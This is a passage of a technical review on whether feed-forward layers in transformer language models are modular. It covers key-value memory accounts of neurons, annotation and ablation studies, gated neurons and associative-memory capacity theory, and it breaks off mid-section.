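# Functional specialisation and modularity of feed-forward layers in transformer language models

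## What a feed-forward layer computes, and what would count as a module

A transformer language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It is a stack of blocks, each containing an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions in the text, and the feed-forward layer then transforms the information at each position separately. Feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in a standard block, but early research on how these models work internally focused mostly on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, still described the role of feed-forward layers as under-explored.

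Researchers do not yet know whether a feed-forward layer is one undivided function, in which every part contributes to everything, or a set of subnetworks that each serve particular facts, skills or kinds of text. If it is made of such subnetworks, engineers could skip the parts that a given input does not need, and could perhaps remove an unwanted ability without damaging the rest. But modularity is easy to claim on weak evidence, because a layer can be divided into parts whose outputs sum exactly to the layer's output, whether or not those parts are meaningful.

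### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

The model cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. Each position then carries a vector of fixed length d. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer takes it as input and adds its output to it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

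*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer architecture. At each position, an attention layer computes a query vector and compares it with key vectors from the current and earlier positions. The layer then adds up the value vectors from those positions, counting each one more heavily the better its key matches the query. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights.

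The feed-forward layer applies the same weights at every position and has no access to other positions. It can use context only through information that attention has already put into the vector. Researchers use the words "key" and "value" for both kinds of layer, but an attention layer computes its keys and values for each text, whereas those of a feed-forward layer are weights that stay fixed once training ends.

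### The layer as a sum over neurons

The original feed-forward layer consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. In the notation of Geva and colleagues, and without the constant bias terms:

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

Here x is the vector at one position, with d entries. K and V each have one row per hidden unit, or neuron. Multiplying x by Kᵀ gives one number per neuron, and f transforms each number separately. Multiplying the result by V gives a vector with d entries, which can be added to the residual stream. In the original transformer, f is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

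Since f acts on each neuron by itself, the formula comes apart into a sum:

FFN(x) = f(x·k₁)v₁ + f(x·k₂)v₂ + … + f(x·kₘ)vₘ

The vector kᵢ is the key of neuron i, vᵢ is its value, and the number f(x·kᵢ) is its activation. So a single neuron does something quite simple. It measures how far x lines up with its key, and it adds its value vector to the stream in that proportion. (Geva and colleagues found that many keys match recognisable patterns in text, which is why anyone suspects the neurons of having separate jobs.)

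The number of neurons m is usually 4d, which gives the feed-forward layer about two-thirds of a block's weights. Attention has four d × d matrices, or 4d² weights: one matrix each for queries, keys and values, and one that carries the heads' results back into the stream. The feed-forward matrices K and V have 4d² weights each, or 8d² together. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, with d = 512 and m = 2,048, an encoder block has about 1.05 million attention weights and 2.10 million feed-forward weights.

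Most current models use a gated version of the layer. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gave each neuron two input vectors instead of one and multiplied their results. With gᵢ for the gate vector and uᵢ for the other input vector, the activation in the variant he named SwiGLU is:

aᵢ = Swish(x·gᵢ) × (x·uᵢ)

and the layer's output is again the sum of all the aᵢvᵢ. Swish(z) is z multiplied by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). For large positive z it is almost equal to z, and for very negative z it is almost zero. The plain gated linear unit, or GLU, has the sigmoid alone in place of Swish. Because a gated layer has three matrices, Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 at d = 768, to keep the parameter count equal. After 524,288 training steps the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.677 with ReLU. He offered no explanation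 for the gain and credited "divine benevolence". The PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen families all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

The feed-forward share of parameters can be well above two thirds in newer designs. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), 32 query heads share two sets of keys and values, which makes the attention matrices smaller. Based on the model's published dimensions, roughly 20.7 billion of the 25.16 billion parameters in its blocks are feed-forward, or 82%.

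### A layer small enough to check by hand

Take a ReLU layer with d = 2 and four neurons, and give it the input x = (2, −1).

| Neuron | Key | x · key | Activation | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | (5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | 1 | 1 | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |

The output is (2, 2) + (−1, 2) = (1, 4).

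If neurons 1 and 4 form one group and neurons 2 and 3 form another, group {1, 4} produces the whole output and group {2, 3} contributes nothing, so a program with this information in advance could have skipped {2, 3}. If the groups are instead {1, 2} and {3, 4}, they produce (2, 2) and (−1, 2). The total is still (1, 4), but now both groups are needed to produce it.

Which grouping looks better also depends on the input. For x = (2, 1), neurons 1 and 2 are active and neurons 3 and 4 are inactive, so {1, 2} and {3, 4} is now the grouping with one entirely inactive group.

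So a feed-forward layer is a sum of subnetworks however its neurons are grouped, whether the network is trained or has random weights. A layer with 4,096 neurons can be split into two equal halves in more than 10¹²⁰⁰ ways. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, relied on the sum holding for any grouping when they sorted the neurons of T5, a Google language model, into groups without changing its parameters or computation. The order of the neurons is also arbitrary, since shuffling the rows of K and V together leaves the output unchanged. The outputs of attention heads also add, as Elhage and colleagues point out, but the designers fix the division into heads before training.

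Researchers call a group of neurons that they treat as one subnetwork an expert. The definition doesn't require the group to be good at anything. In a mixture of experts (MoE), designers define the groups before training and add a router, which selects a few experts for each input and leaves the others unused. In an ordinary layer, called dense, the model computes every neuron for every input. Researchers can also divide a dense layer into experts after training, as Zhang and colleagues did with T5.

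Gating makes it less clear when a neuron is idle. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, stress that Swish gives small negative numbers for inputs a little below zero, where ReLU gives exactly zero. These numbers can still affect the output. If Swish replaces ReLU in the toy layer, with no gate, neurons 2 and 3, which were idle under ReLU, have activations of −0.27 and −0.24 and together add about (−1.19, −0.81). Researchers studying a SwiGLU layer therefore have to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as off. Gerstner and Schütze also note that a gated activation can be strongly negative, so the same neuron can add its value vector in one context and subtract it in another.

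### Three tests for a module

A claim of modularity therefore needs evidence beyond the sum. Modularity has no agreed definition, as the 2022 forum post *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* noted after examining Meta's OPT models. Measures from graph theory, which look for clusters of strongly connected units, fit transformers badly, partly because it is unclear how large a graph should represent an attention layer. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) raises the more general objection that a cluster of units need not correspond to any function, and defines a module as the subset of weights responsible for a particular function. In that spirit, one can ask the following of any proposed grouping of neurons.

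1. Conditional use: do different inputs draw on different groups, with the remaining groups idle or nearly so?
2. Coherent function: do the inputs that activate a group have something in common that one can state, and does the description hold on new texts?
3. Selective harm: does disturbing a group damage its own function much more than other functions?

The toy layer shows how easily a grouping can appear conditionally used on one input. This is harder over many inputs. Geva and colleagues found that between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active on a typical input. If neurons switched on independently of each other, a random group of 32 would be entirely idle about 3% of the time with 10% of neurons active, and practically never with 50% active. A grouping that left most groups idle most of the time would therefore be evidence of real structure. But it would only show that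 certain neurons switch on together, and they might be responding to something as simple as a comma.

Coherent function is harder to judge because the researcher supplies the list of functions. Zhang and colleagues drew up 576 narrow ones, such as telling two senses of a word apart or recognising true statements of one relation, and they concede that their broad categories are coarse and overlap. With thousands of neurons and hundreds of candidate functions, some matches will occur by chance, so the team's comparisons with randomly drawn groups and an untrained network matter as much as the matches themselves.

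An experiment by Csordás and colleagues illustrates selective harm in a small feed-forward network (not a language model). They trained the network to add two pairs of numbers modulo 100, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. Then they froze the weights and learned a mask that deleted as many weights as possible while the network could still add the first pair. The masked network scored 100% on the first pair and 1% (chance) on the second. With the mask inverted, so that only the deleted weights remained, it scored 20% on the first pair and 94% on the second.

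The harm was fairly selective, but both sets of weights did the same job. The network had learned addition twice, apparently because the numbers arrived and left through different units. The experimenters concluded that sharing depends more on where inputs and outputs sit than on how similar the operations are. The same problem could arise in a language model. French and English texts differ more obviously in their tokens than in the skills they require, so a part that serves only French might pass the selective-harm test because of where the data come in, and the test alone would not show what function the part performs.

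### Specialisation, modularity and separability

Papers on this subject sometimes fail to distinguish claims of different strength. The weakest is functional specialisation, which means that a neuron or group of neurons responds much more to one function than to others, or matters much more for it. Modularity also requires specialised neurons to form groups, each of which serves its own function and can be damaged without much effect on the others. A model could have a specialised neuron that is active only on French text but no French module, if the model's French depends mostly on thousands of neurons that English also needs.

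Separability is the extent to which one can remove an ability from a model while keeping another. Suppose that deleting a set of neurons lowers a model's score on code by 50% and its score on prose by 5%. Code and prose are then separable to a useful extent, but the deleted neurons may be scattered and may never have worked as a unit, and the model may still have most of what it needs for code.

### What probing and ablation can show

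In probing, a researcher tries to predict a property of the input from the activations, usually by training a small classifier. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler, related method, measuring how reliably each neuron's highest activation in a text ranks texts with the property above texts without it. Such results bear on conditional use and coherent function, but they cannot show that the model uses the information. If French texts in the toy layer always have a positive first coordinate and English texts a negative one, the activation of neuron 1 identifies French perfectly. If the neuron's value vector were changed from (1, 1) to (0, 0), its activation would still identify French perfectly, but the neuron would contribute nothing to the output.

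Ablation tests the contribution directly. The researcher replaces activations with zero, with their mean, or with their value on another input, and measures how much worse the model performs. Setting neuron 1 to zero in the example changes the output from (1, 4) to (−1, 2). The result can depend on the replacement. If neuron 1 always had an activation between 1.9 and 2.1, replacing it with zero would shift the output by about (2, 2) on every input and might disrupt later layers that depend on this nearly constant term, while replacing it with the mean would shift the output by at most (0.1, 0.1). A large drop in performance on French is hard to interpret without knowing the drop on English and the drop from ablating the same number of random neurons. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because other neurons may be able to perform the same function.

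The reverse experiment is to keep only the supposed module. *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models* proposes removing everything from a model except the parts responsible for writing code. If the right parts are kept, a prompt from Shakespeare should produce code. As the post notes, however, altering the final matrix that scores the vocabulary could produce the same behaviour while the model still processed the Shakespeare internally.

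## Neurons as key-value memories

A key-value memory is a store of paired vectors. A lookup compares a query vector with every key and returns a blend of the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match best. Attention does this with keys and values computed from the text. The sum over neurons in a feed-forward layer has almost the same form, with the input x as the query, which is why a neuron's two weight vectors are called its key and value. According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Vaswani and colleagues pointed out this similarity in 2017.

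If feed-forward layers work like key-value memories, rather than only sharing their mathematical form, the single neuron is a natural candidate for a specialised part. Its key would match one kind of text, and its value would hold what usually follows such text.

### A transformer without feed-forward layers

In *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019) used the similarity between feed-forward layers and attention to build a language model with no feed-forward layers. They dropped the bias terms from an ordinary feed-forward layer and replaced ReLU with softmax, the function that attention uses to turn match scores into positive weights that sum to one. The result is attention over a fixed list of keys and values, which they called persistent vectors. They then combined these vectors with the keys and values from the text and applied a single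 softmax to both.

On enwik8, a benchmark for predicting Wikipedia text character by character, the large version of the model had an error of 0.98 bits per character with 114 million parameters. A transformer with feed-forward layers needed 209 million parameters for the same error. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues removed the persistent vectors, leaving a transformer with only attention, performance was poor.

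So fixed key-value pairs can replace feed-forward layers. But the merged layer is a new design, and part of its success came from the merging, since a variant that kept the feed-forward layers separate and only replaced ReLU with softmax did worse. Geva and colleagues objected that the experiment shows little about what feed-forward layers do in an ordinary transformer.

### What the missing softmax changes

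Geva and colleagues compared the standard formula for a neural memory with the formula for a feed-forward layer:

memory(x) = softmax(xKᵀ)V

FFN(x) = f(xKᵀ)V

The two differ only in the function applied to the match scores. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides by the total, while f treats each score by itself. With the toy layer from before and x = (2, −1), the difference looks like this:

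| Neuron | x · key | ReLU activation | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |

The output is (1, 4) with ReLU and about (0.50, 1.31) with softmax. Doubling x doubles the ReLU output to (2, 8). The softmax output only moves closer to (1, 1), the value of the best-matching neuron, because softmax always returns a weighted average of the values.

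This matters for modularity because softmax makes each neuron's weight depend on the others. Deleting neuron 1 from the softmax version would raise the weight of neuron 4 from 0.26 to 0.84. In the ReLU version, neuron 4 stays at 1 and the output loses exactly what neuron 1 contributed, although the outputs of later layers may still change as a result. An ordinary feed-forward layer can also add nothing when x matches no key, or add hundreds of values at once without any of them weakening the others. Without softmax, each neuron is therefore more independent of the others, but the layer is less like a store from which one retrieves a single entry.

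*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) treats attention and feed-forward layers as one mechanism with different contents. Attention holds associations from the current text, such as the surname of a person just introduced, while feed-forward layers hold lasting ones, such as the name of a celebrity. In its analysis, ReLU makes retrieval more accurate because it sets the weight of poorly matching keys to zero. However, the formulas alone cannot show that training stores such recognisable associations in the layers.

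### What the keys respond to

Geva and colleagues looked for recognisable patterns in the text that activates individual neurons. They used a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million tokens. They randomly sampled ten of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and computed the activation of each of these 160 keys on every prefix of every sentence in the training text. (The sentence "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs".) For each key, a graduate student in language processing examined the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and described any patterns that at least three of them shared. The student labelled each pattern shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a common topic.

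The students found at least one pattern for every key, and 3.6 per key on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic patterns in layers 10 to 16. One key in layer 1 had its highest activations on prefixes ending in "substitutes". A key in layer 13 responded to prefixes ending in a time range, and one in layer 16 responded to text about television shows, regardless of the last word.

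The team also ran a test on 1,600 keys that did not depend on the students' judgement. For each key, they took the 50 prefixes that activated it most strongly, removed the first, the last or a random token, and measured how much the activation changed. Removing the last token changed the activation most, but the effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if the keys there depend on the wider context.

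These results are good evidence that keys are selective, but they don't show that each neuron has only one job. The keys averaged 3.6 patterns each, so many respond to several things. The patterns can also overlap. The paper prints all 25 prefixes for one key in layer 5, to which the student assigned two patterns, "ends with the word 'press'" and "press/news related". The student labelled 21 of the prefixes as ending in "press", which variously refers to pushing a button, a wrestling move and the news media, and only four as news-related. The key seems to respond mainly to the word, with the topic adding little.

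Geva and colleagues did not run a control with randomly chosen prefixes. They argued that three of 25 random prefixes would be unlikely to share a pattern, which is fair for "substitutes" but less so for common words. A word that ends 6% of prefixes, roughly the share of "the" in English, would end at least three of 25 random prefixes almost a fifth of the time.

A semantic key in the upper layers can match a topic such as "television shows" only if attention and earlier layers have already written that information into the residual stream.

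### Reading a value as a ranking of words

A value vector has the same length as the residual stream, so one can multiply it by E, the final matrix that scores the vocabulary, and see which tokens it favours:

p = softmax(vE)

Take a value v = (−1, 2) and a vocabulary of three tokens, with the output vectors (0, 1) for "while", (1, 1) for "the" and (1, 0) for "cat". The scores are 2, 1 and −1, and softmax gives "while" a probability of 71%. A larger activation would give "while" a higher probability but leave the order of the tokens unchanged, so Geva and colleagues worked with the order. In a gated layer, a negative activation reverses the order. The method also assumes that all layers write information in a form compatible with E, an assumption the team called naive.

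If a neuron links a kind of text to the word likely to follow it, its value should score that word highly. The team took the prefix that most strongly activated each key and checked whether the value's top token was the word that came next. In layers 1 to 10 this almost never happened. From layer 11 the rate rose quickly, to 3.5%, compared with about 0.0004% for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary.

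The gap is very large, but the baseline is easy to beat because it gives all 267,744 words in the vocabulary the same chance. Values that give common words high probability would beat it even if they were unrelated to their keys. A harder comparison would have paired each key with the value of another neuron in the same layer. Exact agreement is also a strict criterion, and the correct word did tend to rank higher in the upper layers even where it wasn't first.

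Some neurons fit the account very well. The team picked the 100 values with the most concentrated distributions, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16, and compared each with its key's 50 strongest prefixes. For 46 of them, the value's top token was the actual next word for at least one prefix. One value in layer 15 had the top token "part", which was correct for 92% of the prefixes, including one where the text read "owing in large part". A value in layer 12 had the top token "jail", which was correct for only 4%.

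The near-zero agreement in the lower layers could mean either that those neurons do not predict words at all or that their output is in a form that E cannot decode.

### Hundreds of neurons at once

The students saw only the prefixes that activated each neuron most strongly. Between 10% and 50% of a layer's neurons are active on a typical input, so an average neuron must be active on at least about ten million of the roughly 100 million training prefixes. The students annotated 25 of these for each neuron. A neuron could respond to time ranges when its activation is highest and to many other things when its activation is lower.

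Weaker activations also matter. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) kept the ten largest activations for each token in a middle layer and set the rest to zero. These ten explained only 16% of the variance in the layer's output in Google's Gemma-2-2B and 24% in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so most of the output comes from neurons outside the top ten.

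Geva and colleagues had found similar evidence in their own model. For 4,000 prefixes not seen in training, they compared the top token of each layer's whole output with the top token of every value in that layer. In every layer, the output's top token matched none of the values' top tokens for at least about 68% of the prefixes. Where there was a match, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix had fewer than five tokens in 43%. The team suggested that individual neurons might cache very frequent patterns.

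Some mismatch was inevitable, because 4,096 values can have at most 4,096 different top tokens, or 1.5% of the vocabulary. A sum of values can also easily have a different top token from every value in it. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "tea", 0 to "coffee" and 2 to "juice", while another adds 0, 3 and 2. The totals are 3, 3 and 4, so "juice" scores highest although neither neuron raises it the most. The 68% figure is therefore compatible with each neuron making a definite contribution, but it rules out a layer that usually finds one matching entry and returns its word.

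### Promoting concepts

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, later worked out what such a contribution might be. A neuron with activation m and value v adds mv to the stream, which adds m(e·v) to the score of a token whose output vector is e. Because softmax exponentiates scores, the neuron multiplies the token's weight, before normalisation, by

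exp(m(e·v))

A neuron with an activation of 1 and the value from the three-word example would multiply the weight of "while" by about 7.4 and that of "cat" by 0.37. Each neuron shifts the whole distribution a little, and the proposal was that it shifts a set of related words together.

To test this, graduate students examined the top 30 tokens for each of 160 values from the WikiText model and 120 from GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 12 layers. They looked for a concept shared by at least four of the tokens. For example, one GPT-2 value's top tokens included "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". This time the team also included random vectors with the same mean and spread as the real values.

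| Vectors | WikiText model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Outputs of whole layers | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The figures are the share of top tokens that fitted a concept. For single values and whole layers, they exclude concepts made up of very common words and punctuation. The students found no semantic or grammatical concepts in the random vectors for the WikiText model; all the matches were names.

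The random vectors make this stronger evidence than the annotation of keys. The comparison with whole layers also suggests that splitting the output into neurons reveals structure hidden in the sum, which matters for modularity. However, 45% of the tokens in one model and 63% in the other did not fit any concept. The students may have missed some concepts, as they judged lists of words and word fragments without context and spent 8.5 minutes on each list.

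In the same paper, Geva and colleagues tested whether neurons mostly raise the scores of good candidates or lower those of bad ones. They had guessed in their earlier study that a feed-forward layer might "veto" the leading candidate. They now used 2,000 examples and examined the ten neurons with the largest contributions in each layer. When a token rose to first place in GPT-2 and stayed there, the highest of the ten scores it received from these neurons averaged 8.5 and the lowest −4.9. For tokens that lost first place, the averages were 4.0 and −3.6. They concluded that tokens reach first place because a few neurons push them there, and usually lose it because other tokens overtake them.

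The scores don't fully support that reading. A score of −4.9 is a strong push downwards, even for a token that ranked first. A negative score also doesn't necessarily make a token less likely, because softmax depends only on differences between scores. If a neuron adds −1 to "dog" and −5 to every other word, "dog" becomes more likely. In the last layers of both models, some of the largest contributions strongly lowered the leading candidate's score. The team traced the extreme scores to small clusters of neurons, between 1% and 2% of the total, that were active mostly on very short inputs or when the next word was obvious.

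The team hand-picked ten of GPT-2's values that favoured words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3 while the model continued 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, while perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 21.7 to 25.3. When the team selected the ten values with an automatic toxicity score instead, the share fell only to 52.7%. These results are causal evidence that adding a value to the stream can have roughly the effect that its top tokens suggest. They don't show that the model relies on these values for polite text, because the team only raised activations that would otherwise have been lower. Testing that would take an ablation.

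### Results from gated models

The WikiText model and GPT-2 are small and ungated. The evidence for readable neurons is weaker in newer models. Ye and colleagues sampled 50 neurons from layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, and a single annotator from the team read the ten texts on which each neuron was most active. The annotator judged that six neurons responded to surface patterns and eight to concepts, and found no clear pattern in the other 36. The first study found a pattern for every key, but it required only three similar prefixes out of 25 to count one. The models and layers also differ, so it is hard to say how much of the contrast comes from Ye and colleagues' stricter standard.

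Ye and colleagues also had a language model describe the texts that activate each neuron, then predict from the description where the neuron would be active in new texts. Perfect predictions score 1. Neurons in Gemma-2-2B averaged 0.71, against 0.68 for the same architecture with random weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 0.75 with trained weights and 0.66 with random ones. Sparse autoencoders, another way of dividing up a layer, scored only slightly higher than trained neurons, at 0.78 for Gemma and 0.82 for Llama. Since neurons in a random network score nearly as well as trained ones, being able to describe a neuron's activations is weak evidence that training gave it a function.

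Gerstner and Schütze used only the weights of 12 gated models. For each neuron, they measured the cosine similarity between its input vectors and its value. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons had a value clearly aligned with an input vector, in the same or the opposite direction, and in layers 7 to 11 it was half. Most of these neurons add more of a direction that is already present, provided the gate vector also matches, which Gerstner and Schütze call conditional enrichment. The alignment is rarely complete, so such a neuron probably adds something related to what it detects, as when "Ireland" in the residual stream leads to "Dublin".

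In the last few layers of all 12 models, the balance shifts towards depletion, in which a neuron subtracts the direction it detects. Promotion is therefore an incomplete description of current models, especially near the output. Earlier studies of the ungated models GPT-2 and OPT found depletion neurons mainly in early layers, so findings may not carry over between gated and ungated models. Gerstner and Schütze did not disable any neurons, and they only hypothesise that enrichment is linked to the recall of facts.

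*MemoryLLM* (2026) describes a model whose feed-forward layers are designed to work as key-value memories. The layers take only the token's context-free vector as input, so one can list their activations for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Tokens with similar meanings activated similar keys in all 24 layers. But such tokens tend to have similar vectors, which would produce similar activations even in a layer with random weights.

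### Neurons that compute

The key-value formula can carry out calculations as well as retrieve what training stored, although the word "memory" suggests only retrieval. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) identifies 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that account for most of what the layer contributes to addition. With all the other neurons in the layer set to zero, the model could still add, and most of its errors were on larger numbers. The neurons that mattered for sums with months, weekdays and hours came almost entirely from the same 28, so these neurons specialise in an operation that serves several subjects. There are 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers below 100, so 28 neurons can't each hold the answer to one sum. Each must respond to some property that many sums share.

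Rahman, Din and colleagues (2026), in *The FFN as a Key-Value Memory*, make the strongest claim that feed-forward neurons form separate groups. They used a synthetic task in which the input determines which operation the model must perform, such as a sum or a maximum. They report that attention alone could not do the task, and that the feed-forward layer solved it with very few active neurons, in groups that did not overlap. Their main evidence is a double dissociation, in which disabling one group impairs sums but not maxima and disabling another does the reverse. They call this "definitive causal proof" of modularity.

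A double dissociation is the right kind of evidence because it measures selective harm in both directions, and here it supports modularity in the model they trained. The result may not extend to language models. A task with two distinct operations and an input that distinguishes them makes a clean division more likely, and the small network of Csordás and colleagues split even a single operation in two because its inputs arrived separately. Where a small transformer performs a computation can also depend on its design. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers on addition and counting tasks and found that replacing the dense feed-forward layer with a mixture of experts could shift computation into attention. Rahman and colleagues also describe generalist neurons that route information to specialists. Neurons in the same layer work in parallel,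 so this routing would have to occur between layers.

For real language, Rahman and colleagues used DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words, and found neurons specialised for nouns and verbs. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a comparable result from a much larger model and adds an ablation. Disabling the 5,228 neurons identified as grammar neurons, 1.1% of the total, changed the grammatical category of the next word in 41.2% of cases on average, compared with 3.6% when equally many random neurons were disabled in each layer. The grammar neurons clearly matter more than random ones, but broad damage to the model would also change the category of many words, so the case for specialisation in grammar depends on how well other abilities survive. The neurons are also scattered over all 32 layers, and the experiment doesn't test whether they work together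 as a group.

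## How much an associative memory can store

Theorists have also studied feed-forward layers by working out how many weights a network needs to store a given number of facts. Their results matter for modularity because the memories that need the fewest weights don't store each fact in a separate place.

### Many pairs in one matrix

The simplest associative memory is a single matrix. Suppose it should return the vector v₁ for the input k₁, v₂ for k₂, and so on for N pairs. (Here keys and values are the pairs to store, not the weights of a neuron as in the previous section.) With all vectors written as columns of length d, the matrix is

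W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + v_Nk_Nᵀ

Each product vᵢkᵢᵀ is a d × d table of numbers, and W adds the tables up. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) traces this construction to Kohonen in 1972. Multiplying W by one of the keys gives

Wkⱼ = vⱼ(kⱼ·kⱼ) + Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·kⱼ), summed over all i other than j

If every key has length 1, the first term equals the wanted value. The rest is interference from the other pairs. It vanishes if the keys are perpendicular to each other, but a space of d dimensions can contain at most d perpendicular keys.

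Random keys are nearly perpendicular, and there can be far more of them than exactly perpendicular keys. In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about ±1/√1000, or ±0.03. With 100 random key-value pairs stored, recall returns the wanted value plus the other 99, each scaled by about ±0.03. These 99 point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, so their sum has a length of about √(100/1000) = 0.32, compared with 1 for the wanted value.

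A language model can tolerate much more interference than that, because the right value only has to score higher than the other candidates. With 10,000 pairs, the interference vector is about three times as long as the right value's vector. But the interference is spread over 1,000 dimensions, so it shifts the score of any one value by only about 0.1. The right value scores about 1, and the highest-scoring of the 9,999 wrong values scores about 0.4.

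Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the number of pairs a matrix can hold in this sense grows with d², its number of weights, apart from logarithmic factors. *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* puts the exact limit for n pairs at d² = 2n log n for any choice of matrix. For d = 1,000 that is about 46,000 pairs, or about 22 weights per pair. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) finds the same limit using a simplified version of the problem, and reports that the matrix reaching it works quite differently from the plain sum.

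No part of W belongs to any one pair. Subtracting vⱼkⱼᵀ deletes pair j exactly, but it changes practically every weight in W. Editing methods make rank-one changes of this kind. The pairs are therefore separable, at least for someone who knows the key and the value, but not modular.

### Every trained linear layer is a memory

Gradient descent builds sums of this kind by itself. When a linear layer receives a training input xₜ, the update adds eₜxₜᵀ to its weights, where eₜ is the error signal at the layer's output, multiplied by minus the learning rate. After T inputs, a layer that started from W₀ computes

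Wx = W₀x + Σ eₜ(xₜ·x), summed over all T training inputs

The sum is attention without the softmax, with the new input as the query, the training inputs as the keys, and the error signals as the values. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* calls this the dual form of the layer and credits the underlying mathematics to 1964 work on the perceptron.

The identity holds for any linear layer trained by gradient descent, including the matrices that produce an attention layer's queries, keys and values. It therefore cannot make feed-forward layers special. It doesn't pick out neurons either, since it has one pair per training input, whereas a feed-forward layer has a few thousand neurons, and the same matrix can be broken into other sets of pairs. (It also requires plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the update of each weight separately, break the exact form.)

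A newer result covers the whole feed-forward layer, including its nonlinearity. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *MLPs are Hebbians* that the layer's output on any input can be written as a weighted sum of its outputs on a set of example inputs, with larger weights for examples whose activations are more similar to the input's. The only condition is that the examples are varied enough. The proof does not use training, so a layer with random weights is also a memory in this sense.

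### What the nonlinearity adds

A linear memory passes on weak matches in proportion to their strength, but the nonlinear function in a feed-forward layer can suppress them. In the example of 100 random pairs, suppose each pair has its own neuron, with kᵢ as the key and vᵢ as the value. If the function squares the match, an exact match stays at 1 while a chance match of 0.03 falls to 0.001, and the interference falls from 0.32 to about 0.02. ReLU with a constant of −0.1 added to its input reduces the exact match to 0.9 but sets most chance matches to zero, so more than nine in ten queries would have no interference.

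Most people probably imagine this layer when they hear "key-value memory". *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (Wang and Sato, 2025) uses a version of it in a theoretical model, with one neuron for every token in the vocabulary. The neuron's key is the token's vector, and its value encodes the probabilities of the tokens that may follow. Such a layer would be about as modular as possible, but it needs many weights. A neuron has 2d weights, so in 1,000 dimensions each pair takes 2,000 weights, about ninety times as many as in the best linear matrix.

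Nichani and colleagues get the benefit of the nonlinearity without that cost. In the simple version of their construction, each of the m neurons has a random key w, which matches nothing in particular. Its value is a sum over all the stored answers, each weighted by a polynomial of the match between w and the key that belongs to that answer. A single neuron is useless. Added over many neurons, however, the output comes close to

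Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·x)ᵖ, summed over all stored pairs

for a chosen power p, and the power suppresses the weak matches just as squaring did above. The number of pairs such a layer can hold grows with md, and so with its number of weights, again apart from logarithmic factors. Every fact is in every neuron. If one deleted half the neurons at random, recall would become noisier for all the facts, and no particular group of them would disappear.

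### Facts in attention matrices

Nichani and colleagues then asked where a whole transformer could store its facts. In their synthetic task, a text contains a subject, such as a country, and a relation, such as "capital", hidden among noise tokens, and the model has to produce the answer. They proved that a model with one attention layer followed by one feed-forward layer can reach 100% accuracy in two ways.

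In the first, attention picks out the subject and the relation and passes on the sum of their vectors, which the feed-forward layer uses to look up the answer. The number of feed-forward weights needed is roughly proportional to the number of facts.

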